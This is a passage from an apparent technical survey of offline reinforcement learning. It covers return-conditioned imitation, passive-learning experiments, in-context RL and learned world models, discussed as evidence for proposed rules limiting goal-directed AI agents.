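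In training, the software can relabel an episode by treating any situation the episode reached as its goal. If an operator drove the delivery robot to the hospital by way of the library, the first part of the trip is also a successful trip to the library. A common reward is −1 for every step until the robot arrives, which the software can compute from the log for any such goal. A dataset of unscored behaviour can therefore train an agent to seek goals, even if an inspector might think it is only useful for imitation.

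Relabelling within one episode only teaches the agent to reach places that the episode later reached. To get new combinations, the software also pairs situations from one episode with goals from another. Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, point out that random pairing makes it possible to stitch episodes together but also produces many unreachable goals, such as one on the far side of a wall. These pairs add noise, and a pessimistic algorithm may imitate actions that were good for some other goal.

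Yang and Pajarinen trained a classifier to estimate which goals can be reached from a given state, then gave the goals it rated as likely a higher chance of being sampled. They tested this on six simulated tasks with a robot arm or hand, and in the best case it improved performance by nearly 50 per cent over the baseline. They also cite earlier studies in which leading offline methods, trained on logs of mostly poor episodes, often did little better than the average episode in the log. Stitching, or combining parts of different episodes into a better one, is possible in principle, but ordinary algorithms don't do it reliably.

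*OGBench*, a benchmark from Park and colleagues (2024), separately tests the abilities that goal-conditioned learning requires. Its 85 datasets cover eight kinds of environment and include tests of stitching, long tasks, image inputs and randomness. In experiments with six algorithms, methods that had looked similar on older benchmarks performed very differently, so a good overall score is weak evidence of which abilities an agent has.

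Long tasks remain difficult. Suppose the discount γ is 0.99 and the reward is −1 per step. If a good route to the goal takes 10 steps and a worse one takes 12, their values differ by 1.8. If the routes take 500 and 502 steps, their values differ by only 0.013. A small error in the network's estimate will then make it hard to tell which route is better, and errors from repeated backups make this worse.

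Choi, Lee and Seo (2026) break long tasks into shorter ones in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*. Given the current state and the final goal, their network produces a series of intermediate goals, from the farthest to the nearest, and then an action. During training, the intermediate goals are states taken at regular intervals from logged episodes, with more weight on those that bring the agent closer to the final goal. They report better results than strong offline baselines on navigation and object-handling tasks.

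Their value function is a goal-conditioned version of implicit Q-learning, but it applies the asymmetric loss directly to observed outcomes, without a separate network for actions. Kostrikov and colleagues avoided this shortcut because it treats lucky outcomes as the result of good decisions. It does little harm in a simulator where actions have predictable results, but would presumably be more of a problem for a robot in traffic.

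Offline agents therefore pass a limited version of the retargeting test. They can reach a goal from a starting point even if no logged episode connected the two, as long as the log contains situations like the goal. Asking the delivery robot to avoid noise is a different kind of request, because it changes what counts as a good trip, not just where the trip ends. The fourth test requires useful intermediate steps that nobody demonstrated. The chain-of-goals policy gives only weak evidence on this test, because it learns its intermediate goals from places that logged agents visited.

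### The passive learner

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) presents the main experimental evidence against learning from fixed data. The idea came from a 1963 psychology experiment in which Held and Hein linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the active animal developed normal visual abilities.

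Ostrovski and colleagues paired two DQN-type agents. In each Atari game, the active agent took 200 million steps and learned from its experience. The passive agent had the same kind of network and trained on the same batches of data in the same order, but its own play never contributed any data. The only other difference was the random starting weights.

The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that had been enough for its twin. This happened across 57 Atari games and several simple control tasks, and also with a different agent design. Halfway through training, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of situations on average.

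In a second version of the experiment, both agents started with the same weights. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent, copied it, and froze the original. The copy then trained on data that the frozen agent generated by playing. Although the copy began with a good policy and learned from that same policy's behaviour, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games.

They tested three possible causes:

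- Bootstrapping, which means training a network towards targets that depend on its own estimates. When the passive agent used the active agent's targets instead, it stopped overestimating values relative to its twin, but the gap in performance shrank only slightly. The collapse also occurred when the copied agent learned to predict the actual logged returns, with no bootstrapping at all. Bootstrapping made errors larger but didn't cause the failure.

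- The data. A skilled agent nearly always takes its preferred action, so its log says little about the alternatives. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent did better relative to it. A larger store of past experience also helped, though it mostly delayed the failure.

- The network's generalisation from common actions to rare ones. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse. Wider networks narrowed the gap in a simple control task, and deeper ones widened it. When the passive agent shared all but the last layer of the active agent's network, it matched the active agent.

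Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that the data and the network's generalisation together cause the failure. They also found that the gap narrowed substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50 per cent.

They conjecture that, without strong regularisation or other built-in constraints, deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data, and some interaction is mostly necessary. That qualification is important because their passive agent used an algorithm designed for live learning and had no pessimism to protect it from untried actions. The experiment shows what happens if a developer simply disconnects an ordinary agent from its environment, which few developers working under a fixed-data rule would do.

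The 40-game experiment a year later weakens the general conjecture. It used the same family of games and the same basic learning method, but added a penalty, far more varied data and a different network, and its agent outperformed the average play in the logged data. Deeper networks also improved its performance, whereas Ostrovski and colleagues had found that depth made passive learning worse.

Scaling hasn't removed the problem, since the large agents still needed pessimistic value estimates. The 40-game experiment also didn't repeat the paired comparison, in which an active and a passive agent of the same design learn from the same stream of data. It shows that offline agents can do well, but not that interaction has stopped being useful. The hope that using data committed in advance will prevent competent agents depends on the passive learner still failing when developers use methods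 built for fixed data. The robot and game results are evidence against that.

### Narrow tasks and borrowed exploration

These benchmarks reward success at one game, maze or set of movements, and even the 40-game agent had a separate output for each game. An agent that can cross a maze by a new route has some of the competence described in the first two tests. But it has no opportunity to resist shutdown or gather resources for an unrelated purpose, so the experiments can't show whether it would.

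Like the theorems, the experiments take the reward or the goal as given. In StarCraft, winning is an obvious reward, but a developer training an assistant on recorded office work would have to decide what counts as success, and could easily reward the wrong thing.

The Atari logs record the trial and error of online agents, so offline agents trained on them can learn from exploration they didn't do themselves, as the theory allows. Human logs don't contain this exploration by online agents, but agents trained on the kitchen demonstrations did little better than imitation, and the best Pokémon agents also used self-play. It is still unclear how much of the difference comes from who produced the data and how much from its amount and variety.

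## Experiments with imitation conditioned on the desired result

Value learning improves on the behaviour in its data by estimating how good each action is, but those estimates cause most of its problems. Another family of methods avoids them. Developers train a network to imitate the logged actions, as in behavioural cloning, but also give it the result the logged agent went on to obtain as an input. To use the network, the user sets that input to the result they want. In return-conditioned imitation, the result is a return. The training procedure alone looks like ordinary imitation.

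### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, gave the method its best-known form. They use a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, which takes a sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Each step of an episode becomes three tokens: the return-to-go (the sum of rewards from that step to the end), the situation and the action. The three-episode log becomes

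- 0, A, left, 0, B, down
- 1, A, right
- 10, D, move to B, 10, B, up

The software can fill in the returns because the log records how each episode ended.

In training, the network receives a stretch of recent steps and predicts the logged action at each one. Training uses no Bellman backup and no penalty on untried actions. Chen and colleagues conjecture that their method doesn't need pessimism because it doesn't search for the action with the highest estimated value. The agent never computes action values, so it can't choose an action because its value was overestimated.

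To run the trained network, the user enters a target return and the starting situation, and the network outputs an action. The software then subtracts the resulting reward from the target and repeats the process. If a user asks the delivery robot for a return of 15 and it spends 5 minutes on the road at minus 1 a minute, the target rises to 20. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set the initial target above the highest return theoretically possible.

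The idea comes from "upside-down" reinforcement learning, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2019. His method predicts actions from desired rewards, whereas ordinary methods predict rewards from actions. The early versions were for agents still gathering experience. Chen and colleagues applied the idea to fixed logs and gave the network a much longer history as input.

Seeing earlier steps as well as the current one makes a large difference to the Decision Transformer's performance. Cutting its input to a single step lowered its score from 267.5 to 73.9 on the Atari game Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong. "Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling" suggests that earlier steps help the network identify which of the many logged policies it is imitating.

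### How well it works

Chen and colleagues used 1 per cent of the DQN-Replay data for four Atari games, with scores scaled so that 100 matches a professional player. They also used a small puzzle called Key-to-Door, in which the agent starts in a room with a key, crosses an empty room and reaches a door. The door gives a reward only if the agent picked up the key. The training data for the puzzle were 10,000 episodes of random actions, and random play succeeds 3.1 per cent of the time.

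| Task | Clone | Clone of the best 10% | Conservative Q-learning | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 138.9 | 28.5 | 211.1 | 267.5 |
| Q*bert | 17.3 | 6.6 | 104.2 | 15.4 |
| Pong | 85.2 | 2.5 | 111.9 | 106.1 |
| Seaquest | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Trained on data from aimless play in the Key-to-Door task, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time, against 13.3 per cent for conservative Q-learning. However, a model trained to imitate only the successful episodes reached 95.1 per cent, so filtering the data is enough to explain the Decision Transformer's result.

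The method also works well when rewards arrive late. Chen and colleagues changed a simulated hopping task so that the whole reward arrived at the last step. Conservative Q-learning's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer's barely changed, from 107.6 to 107.3. Value learning has to pass a late reward back one step at a time, whereas the return-to-go includes it at every step.

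On nine walking and running tasks from D4RL, Chen and colleagues' Decision Transformer scored a total of about 673, and conservative Q-learning scored about 575. That lead is doubtful because Chen and colleagues took the 575 from the original conservative Q-learning paper, and the same algorithm scored 698.5 on tasks with the same names in Kostrikov and colleagues' comparison.

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one network of 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games. The data held 4.1 billion steps from DQN agents at every stage of learning. The network predicts which returns are likely and the software picks one from the high end, so the user doesn't have to choose a target score for each game. Averaged over the middle half of the games, the logged play scored 101 per cent of human level and the agent scored 126 per cent. The agent beat a behavioural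 clone with the same architecture in 31 of the 41 games. Performance rose steadily with the size of the network, although agents trained on a single game still did better. The experiment used only one random seed because training took so much compute.

They also compared the agent with the best score in the log, which is the strong form of the first test of goal-directedness. The agent scored well above it in a number of games. But the comparison used the agent's three best attempts, so it is evidence of what the agent can sometimes do, not of how it usually plays.

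Return-conditioned imitation depends heavily on having good episodes to imitate. In the 40-game Q-learning experiment described earlier, it scored well below the average logged play when the log ended before the DQN agents had become good.

### Why it may not stitch

In the three-episode log, the best return seen at A is 1. If a user asks for that return at A, the network imitates the agent that went right and gets 1, whereas value learning gets 10.

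Asking for 10 at A doesn't reliably help, because no agent that started there ever got 10, so the network has no example to imitate. A user could ask for 0 at A, which sends the agent left, and then for 10 at B. But the user would have to know the best route already, and under the standard procedure the request at B would still be 0. Changing the request at B may also fail with a Decision Transformer, because its input includes the earlier steps, and the only logged agent that reached B from A then went down.

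*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) proves that the method fails on an example much like this one, even with unlimited data. The paper also tests whether neural networks can avoid the problem by generalising. The agent, a point, had to pass a wall to reach a goal. Some logged episodes went upwards from the start, and others began at the left side and went on to the goal. A simple network that saw only the current situation did almost as well as value learning, but the Decision Transformer failed completely. Adding episodes that went right from the start made the simple network fail too. It had succeeded earlier only because the usual behaviour happened to lead to where the good episodes began.

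Return-conditioned imitation is weaker because it needs whole episodes that went well, whereas value learning needs only well-covered steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a right action worth 1 and a wrong action worth 0, and the choice doesn't affect the next situation. If the logged agents choose at random, half of the records at every step show the right action, and the coverage coefficient is just 2. But only about one episode in a million gets all 20 steps right, so a log of ordinary size will contain no example of the return the user wants.

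Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give a guarantee. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the request falls by the reward received at each step, then with unlimited data the average return falls short of the request by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

where ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, α is the smallest share of logged episodes, from any starting point, that obtained the requested return, and H is the number of steps. In a fully predictable world ε is 0, and the agent gets exactly what the user asks for, provided that some logged episodes did. With ε at one in a thousand, α at one in ten and H at 20, the bound is 4.8 out of a possible 20. If only one episode in a hundred obtained the return, the bound rises to about 41, which is no guarantee at all.

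Another experiment used a log of random walks around a goal that gave a reward of 1 per step, surrounded by a larger ring that gave −1 per step. Walks that reached the goal usually spent more steps in the ring than at the goal, so very few had a positive return. The return-conditioned agents never learned to get a positive return. When the reward instead rose smoothly towards the goal, they did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning.

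Return-conditioned imitation works better on small logs of human demonstrations. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested it on a task where a simulated hand manipulates a pen. With only 25 human demonstrations, the Decision Transformer beat both of the value-learning methods they tried. Value learning did better on a log of 5,000 expert episodes. A developer with a modest set of good but imperfect human recordings might therefore get better results from return-conditioned imitation, while one with a large and varied log would do better with value learning.

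### Mistaking luck for skill

Suppose half the agents in a log took a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise loses 5, while the other half took a safe option that pays 3. The gamble returns 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 on average. Yet if a user asks the network for a return of 10, it will gamble every time, because only the gamble ever returned 10.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give the policy that return-conditioned imitation learns from unlimited data:

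π(a | s, g) = b(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here b(a | s) is the share of logged agents that took action a in situation s, g is the requested return, and P(g | s, a) is how often that return followed the action. An action's other outcomes do not enter the formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the effect as favouring actions with a high upper tail over those with a high average.

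Asking for 3 would solve the problem here, but a modest request doesn't always work. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, constructed a game in which a safe option always pays 1 and one of the gambles sometimes pays 1 too, although it loses 2.5 on average. Gambles made up a third of the logged episodes that returned 1. An agent that imitates those episodes averages

⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2.5 = −0.17

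In other cases, no requested result makes the agent choose the good action reliably. Suppose a good action yields a reward of 1 nine times in ten, a bad action yields 1 one time in ten, and nine in ten logged agents chose the bad one. Both actions then account for the same number of successes in the data, so an agent asked for 1 picks the good action only half the time.

More data doesn't help, because the selected episodes misrepresent the odds. The gamble wins in every episode that returned 10. Paster and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that an episode achieved it gives no extra information about how chance events turned out. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, their return-conditioned agent won about 57 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for conservative Q-learning. It did no better with 5 million frames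 than with a twentieth as many.

This failure mostly doesn't show up in the standard benchmarks, because Atari games and simulated robots are almost predictable, unlike conversation and driving. An agent that gambles is less competent than one trained on the same data could be, but it is no closer to being a tool, because it still chooses actions for their results.

### Repairs

ESPER, a method by Paster and colleagues, sorts the logged episodes into clusters and replaces each episode's return with its cluster's average. The clusters must reflect what the agent did but not how chance events turned out. To enforce this, ESPER trains a second network to predict the next situation and adjusts the clusters until including an episode's cluster as an input no longer improves the prediction. It then trains the usual imitator on the averaged returns. In the example above, all the gambles get −3.5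 and all the safe choices get 3, so asking for 3 selects the safe option. ESPER won 81 per cent of games of 2048. It depends on a good model of how the environment behaves, and its training can be unstable.

Methods that try to fix the lack of stitching bring back value learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls stitching the "central limitation" of Decision Transformers and devotes a section to variants that attempt it. One variant, QDT, uses learned values to relabel the returns in the log. At A, it could replace the 0 for going left with 10, and a request for 10 would then send the agent left.

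In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) train a value network alongside the imitator. During training, they randomly raise or lower the requested return and penalise the imitator if a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value. The value network learns by Bellman backups that use the action the imitator would choose if the request were higher. With a small increase, the backups give the value of the logged behaviour, while with a large one they approach the value of the best policy that the log supports.

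Yang and Zhang report these scores for their method, Q-ALIGN DT:

| Task | Implicit Q-learning | Decision Transformer | Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine walking and running tasks, total | 688.8 | 685.4 | 856.9 |
| U-shaped maze | 87.5 | 65.6 | 96.4 |
| Medium maze ("play" log) | 71.2 | 4.3 | 85.6 |
| Medium maze ("diverse" log) | 70.0 | 1.2 | 76.2 |

The plain Decision Transformer almost never crosses the medium maze, which requires stitching, but the repaired version usually does. Most of this gain probably comes from the value network, which Yang and Zhang had to train with implicit Q-learning in the mazes. They did not report results for the large mazes.

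Yang and Zhang also tested whether an agent delivers the return that the user requests, even when the request is low. Chen and colleagues had reported a close match between requested and achieved returns on several tasks, including HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal. Yang and Zhang found that the Decision Transformer hardly responded to the request on HalfCheetah. Across nine logs, its typical error was 21.4 points, against 9.0 for Q-ALIGN DT. Some other methods that use value networks had errors above 30, because they push the agent towards the highest value whatever the user requests.

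Better control of the return can make an agent easier to redirect. Yang and Zhang trained Q-ALIGN DT only on logs of HalfCheetah running forward, then asked it to hold particular speeds by requesting the matching returns. It scored −142.3 (closer to zero is better), compared with −764.6 for the Decision Transformer and −121.6 for a method trained specifically on the speed task. Q-ALIGN DT therefore partly passes the second test of goal-directedness, but speed was already a large part of the reward, and a user couldn't use the same method to request something the reward doesn't measure, such as running quietly.

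*RvS* (2021) redirects an agent more directly by replacing the return with a situation the user wants it to reach. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the small, simple networks in *RvS* matched the Decision Transformer on most walking and running tasks, so conditioning on the desired result seems to matter more than using a transformer.

Researchers are still extending the original design. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (Tatematsu and Wachi, 2025) uses the rewards in the log to set a suitable target for each game, which improved scores across many Atari games without further training. *Decision Titan* (2026) uses test-time training, in which a model keeps adjusting itself while in use, to give such agents a longer memory. If that technique spreads, it will be harder to separate training from use in a rule about committed data.

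### When imitation is reinforcement learning

Even without a value network, imitation weighted towards high returns can amount to reinforcement learning. To show this, we need a measure of how far one pattern of behaviour departs from another. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the logged behaviour produces the episode τ, and let p(τ) be the probability under some new behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

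KL(p ‖ π₀) = Σ p(τ) · log( p(τ) / π₀(τ) )

where the sum runs over all episodes. It is zero only if the two behaviours are identical. It grows as the new behaviour favours episodes that were rare in the log, and it is infinite if the new behaviour includes an episode that the logged behaviour could never produce.

A common objective in reinforcement learning is to maximise the expected return minus this divergence:

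E[ R(τ) ] − KL(p ‖ π₀)

where the average is over episodes drawn from p. Developers use the same kind of objective when they tune language models with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Now define a reweighted version of the log,

p*(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp( R(τ) ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since R(τ) is the logarithm of exp(R(τ)), the objective can be rearranged into

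log Z − KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is smallest when p equals p*. Sampling episodes in proportion to π₀(τ) · exp(R(τ)) therefore gives exactly the behaviour that maximises expected return minus KL divergence from the logged data.

In the example of the two episodes that began at A, an agent that copies the log has an expected return of 0.5 and no divergence, so the objective is 0.5. Always going right gives a return of 1 but a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, so the objective is 0.31. The reweighted behaviour goes right 73 per cent of the time and achieves the highest possible objective, 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62. If the rewards count ten times as much, it goes right over 99.99 per cent of the time.

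The multi-game agent built by Lee, Nachum and colleagues first draws a target return with probability proportional to P(R) · exp(κR), where P(R) is the network's predicted probability of return R, R is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and κ is 10. It then draws an action that fits the target. Both steps happen when the agent is used, and its training is ordinary prediction. A rule that banned reinforcement learning but permitted imitation of scored episodes could let developers build much the same agent.

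Reweighting whole episodes is equivalent to a policy that an agent could carry out only if outcomes are predictable, because it also reweights luck. In the gambling example, exp(R) averages about 2,203 for the gamble and 20 for the safe option, so the reweighted behaviour gambles 99 per cent of the time. A real agent controls only its action, so it should compare the exponentials of the average returns, which are about 0.03 for the gamble and 20 for the safe option. It should therefore play safe over 99 per cent of the time.

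### A fixed return or a top percentile

A developer can also sort the logged episodes by return and clone only the top tenth. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that this is nearly the same as return-conditioned imitation, but with a condition of "a return of at least g" instead of "a return of exactly g". They find that the two methods have similar data requirements, apart from how much of the log each one uses. Percentile cloning discards nine-tenths of it, while the return-conditioned network can learn how the world works from poor episodes.

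Chen and colleagues found the same pattern. On eight logs from simulated robots, where data were plentiful, the Decision Transformer and a clone trained on only the best tenth of the data had average scores within two points of each other. On Breakout, where data were scarce, the clone scored 28.5 and the Decision Transformer 267.5. They also point out that finding the best percentage to imitate requires testing the resulting clones in the environment, which a developer limited to the log can't do.

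Selecting a fraction ρ of the episodes limits how far the agent can move from the logged behaviour, because the KL divergence is exactly log(1/ρ). For the top tenth that is 2.3 nats, whatever the returns are. Requesting a fixed return sets no such limit. If one logged episode in a million obtained that return, the divergence is 13.8 nats, and if none did, the network has to extrapolate and the formula no longer applies. Someone who wants a model to stay near its data therefore has reason to prefer the percentile, since the developer sets it before training and the user can't change it later.

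Selecting episodes by percentile also reduces the effect of luck without removing it. In the gambling log, 5 per cent of episodes are winning gambles and 50 per cent are safe choices. The top tenth therefore contains equal numbers of each, and a policy cloned from it averages −0.25. That is much better than the −3.5 from conditioning on a return of 10, but far below the 3 from always playing safe.

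### Logs of agents that were learning

The agents described so far don't improve with practice after training ends. That can change if the log contains records of other agents learning.

Suppose a robot has to find the fastest of three bridges, and the fastest one differs from city to city. For each city, the log holds the complete history of a learning agent that tries every bridge and then settles on the fastest. A network is trained to predict the agent's next action from the history so far. Late in the history, it must compare the earlier trip times, because they determine which bridge the agent will choose. In a new city, with each trip added to its input, the trained network should try the bridges and settle on the fastest. Its weights don't change, because its input contains everything it learns about the city. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

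*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) trained a transformer on the histories of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as it learned many separate tasks. The transformer learned to predict each action from everything before it, across many episodes. On new tasks, it improved its own performance while its weights stayed frozen, including on tasks with rare rewards and tasks with image inputs. It also needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated. A model trained to copy only fully trained experts would not learn to improve this way, because those experts no longer explore.

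*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of record. Each training example for its Decision-Pretrained Transformer contains some interactions with a task, a situation from that task, and the best action there, which the network learns to predict. Without being trained to do either, the network explored when it gathered its own interactions in a new task and was cautious when it received a fixed set of them. It explores because, when the interactions leave several actions as candidates for the best one, it spreads its predictions across them, and sampling from those predictions amounts to trying each in turn.

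The network can provably learn faster than the algorithms that produced its training interactions, but training it requires already knowing the best actions in the training tasks. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) places this method in a wider framework, in which one algorithm collects the interactions and another, possibly better, supplies the actions to imitate.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that models can also learn, from purely passive data, how to experiment to find out what causes what, and can apply these strategies once they can act, especially if the data include explanations. Its experiments rely on simplifying assumptions, and it leaves open whether the result would hold in practice without them.

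These results weaken one of the two reasons for fixing data in advance, namely that a system without new trials should do roughly what its teachers did. A model of this kind carries out its trials after deployment, when no training run is taking place. A rule that data must be fixed in advance would not apply to those trials, even if it covered every training run in the model's history. A robot that found one bridge closed could try the others and remember which one worked, as the third test of goal-directedness requires.

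A regulator could limit this improvement by controlling what a deployed model keeps in its input, because with frozen weights, clearing the record of past attempts removes the improvement. Regulators might also find warning signs in the training data, since histories of agents improving over many episodes look different from expert demonstrations.

Live training still seems to have an advantage. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* explicitly does not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and it predicts that models fine-tuned through their own actions will develop more robust strategies. Ostrovski and colleagues similarly found that a passive agent improved when some of its data came from its own play. Like the offline Atari agents, Algorithm Distillation relies on exploration by other agents, because its histories come from agents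 that learned by live trial and error.

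## Reinforcement learning inside a simulator learned from fixed data

Developers can use the fixed data to build a simulator in which an agent practises during training, without acting in the real environment. The simulator is a world model, a network that takes a situation and an action and predicts the next situation.

1. Developers train the world model on the log by ordinary prediction, and train a reward model on the logged rewards.
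2. The policy starts from a logged situation and picks an action. The world model predicts what follows, the policy picks again, and so on. Researchers call the resulting made-up episode an imagined rollout.
3. The reward model scores each step of the rollout.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely, and the updated policy goes back to step 2.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) point out in *MOPO* that most value-learning methods consider untried actions only in situations that the log contains. A world model can also let the policy practise in situations outside the log. Even if the delivery robot's operators never moved a bin out of a doorway, a good world model might predict that pushing one clears the doorway, and then predict the corridor beyond. The policy could practise the whole manoeuvre and so perhaps pass the fourth test of goal-directedness.

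### Errors that the policy can exploit

The policy also trains on the world model's errors. If no operator in the log drove into a parked van, the model may predict that the robot passes through one, and a policy trained to save time will then learn to drive at vans. Because the log is fixed, no data from real collisions is added to correct this prediction.

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies for simulated robots in a learned world model without any safeguard. The policies at first did about as well as earlier value-learning methods, but after a few hundred updates their performance often fell quickly, which suggests that they had begun to exploit errors in the model.

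MOPO's safeguard is to replace the reward in each imagined step with

r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u(s, a) estimates how wrong the world model might be about action a in situation s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Take the untried "jump" at situation B in the three-episode log. If the model predicts a reward of 14 with an uncertainty of 12, and λ is 1, jumping is worth only 2. Going up is worth nearly 10, because the log shows what happens.

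Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the model's true error, the learned policy's real return is at least

the maximum over policies π of [ return of π − 2λ · (total u along π's imagined path) ]

so the agent does nearly as well as any policy whose path the model can predict accurately. The theory asks for a very large λ, however. If all we know is that no reward exceeds 1, and the discount γ is 0.99, λ should be 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99. A model that puts just 1 per cent of its probability in the wrong place would then incur a penalty of 0.99, enough to cancel almost any reward. In practice developers choose λ by hand, and u is an estimate without guarantees. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes u as the disagreement among several networks, which measures ignorance. Yu and colleagues actually used the largest standard deviation that any of their networks predicted, so their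 penalty also falls on outcomes that are random but well understood.

MOReL uses a cut-off instead. It trains four world models and compares their predictions. If any two differ by more than a threshold, the imagined episode moves to a halt state with a large negative reward. MOPO lets a policy cross a short unfamiliar stretch if the reward beyond it is high enough, whereas MOReL ends the episode there. Under both methods, a situation can be absent from the log without counting as unknown. In MOReL, for example, the policy may push the bin if all four models make similar predictions about it.

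Yu and colleagues tested the limits of this by taking logs of a simulated cheetah and a simulated ant learning to run forwards, and changing the rewards. The cheetah was now rewarded for jumping while it ran, and the ant for running at a 30-degree angle.

| Task | Average logged return | Best logged return | Best value-learning method | World model, no penalty | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, jumping | −1,022.6 | 1,808.6 | 1,069.9 | 2,971.4 | 4,016.6 |
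| Ant, at an angle | 866.7 | 2,311.9 | 2,333 | 13.6 | 2,530.9 |

The jumping cheetah more than doubled the best return in its log, so it clearly passed the strong form of the first test. It is also evidence that old data can serve a new goal, although the new goal required training a new policy. The value-learning methods in the comparison were early ones and did not include conservative or implicit Q-learning.

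MOReL trained a simulated hopper to score 3,642 from the log of a half-trained policy that scored about 1,000. From the log of an untrained policy that moved at random, it still reached 2,354. But on D4RL's mixture of expert and weaker hopping data, plain cloning scored 111.9, while MOPO, which also learns a simulator, scored 23.7. Training in a learned simulator can therefore do worse than copying the data when good demonstrations are available.

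Researchers still use both safeguards. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for physical robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends imagined rollouts where the model stops being reliable, much as MOReL does.

### Dreamer 4

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) applied imagined practice to a much harder problem, the video game Minecraft, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Players gather wood, craft better and better tools and dig for ore. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which is made from smelted iron. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond.

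The log held 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, with the screen video, their actions and a record of events such as picking up an item. OpenAI had collected it for an earlier agent, VPT. The new agent, Dreamer 4, trained in three phases without interacting with the game.

In the first phase, a network learned to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and actions. People playing inside this simulator could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft simulator. The new simulator's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

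In the second phase, the researchers trained the network to predict the contractors' actions and rewards for 20 named tasks, such as mining iron ore. This produced a reward model and a behavioural clone that takes a task as input. The researchers did not let the frame predictions use the task as an input, because the simulator might then have learned to produce a diamond whenever the task was to get one. They also trained the frame predictions on ordinary play, because training on selected successes would have made the simulator too optimistic.

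In the third phase, the policy practised in imagined rollouts that began from recorded situations. For each step, the software calculated the advantage, meaning how much better the rollout turned out than a value network had expected. Training then minimised

½ · (average of log π(a|s) where the advantage is negative) − ½ · (average of log π(a|s) where it is not) + 0.3 · KL(π ‖ clone)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. The first two terms make disappointing actions rarer and successful ones more common. The KL divergence keeps the policy close to the clone from the second phase. The formula has no penalty for the simulator's uncertainty, so the KL term presumably does much of the work that u does in MOPO.

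Hafner and colleagues then ran 1,000 test episodes in the real game. Each lasted 60 minutes and began in a new random world with an empty inventory. The figures are the percentages of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

| Item | VPT | Clone from scratch | Clone built on Gemma 3 | Clone built on the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
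| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |

Only Dreamer 4 found any diamonds, and it did so in 0.7 per cent of episodes.

VPT is a weak baseline here because it doesn't take a task as input, so it can't be told what to do next. Its developers used the contractors' recordings to train a network that infers actions from video, labelled 270,000 hours of YouTube footage with it, and trained VPT to imitate the labelled actions. They later added live reinforcement learning, which this comparison leaves out. The agent built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model from Google, is a fairer baseline. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe more than twice as often as that agent.

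### What the imagined practice added

The last two columns of the table differ only in the third phase, imagined practice, which raised the rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent. The world model had already made a larger difference before any practice, since cloning on top of its learned representations gave 16.9 per cent, against 0.6 per cent for cloning from scratch. Practice helped most with late items and made almost no difference to early ones. It also cut the average time to reach the iron pickaxe in successful episodes from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

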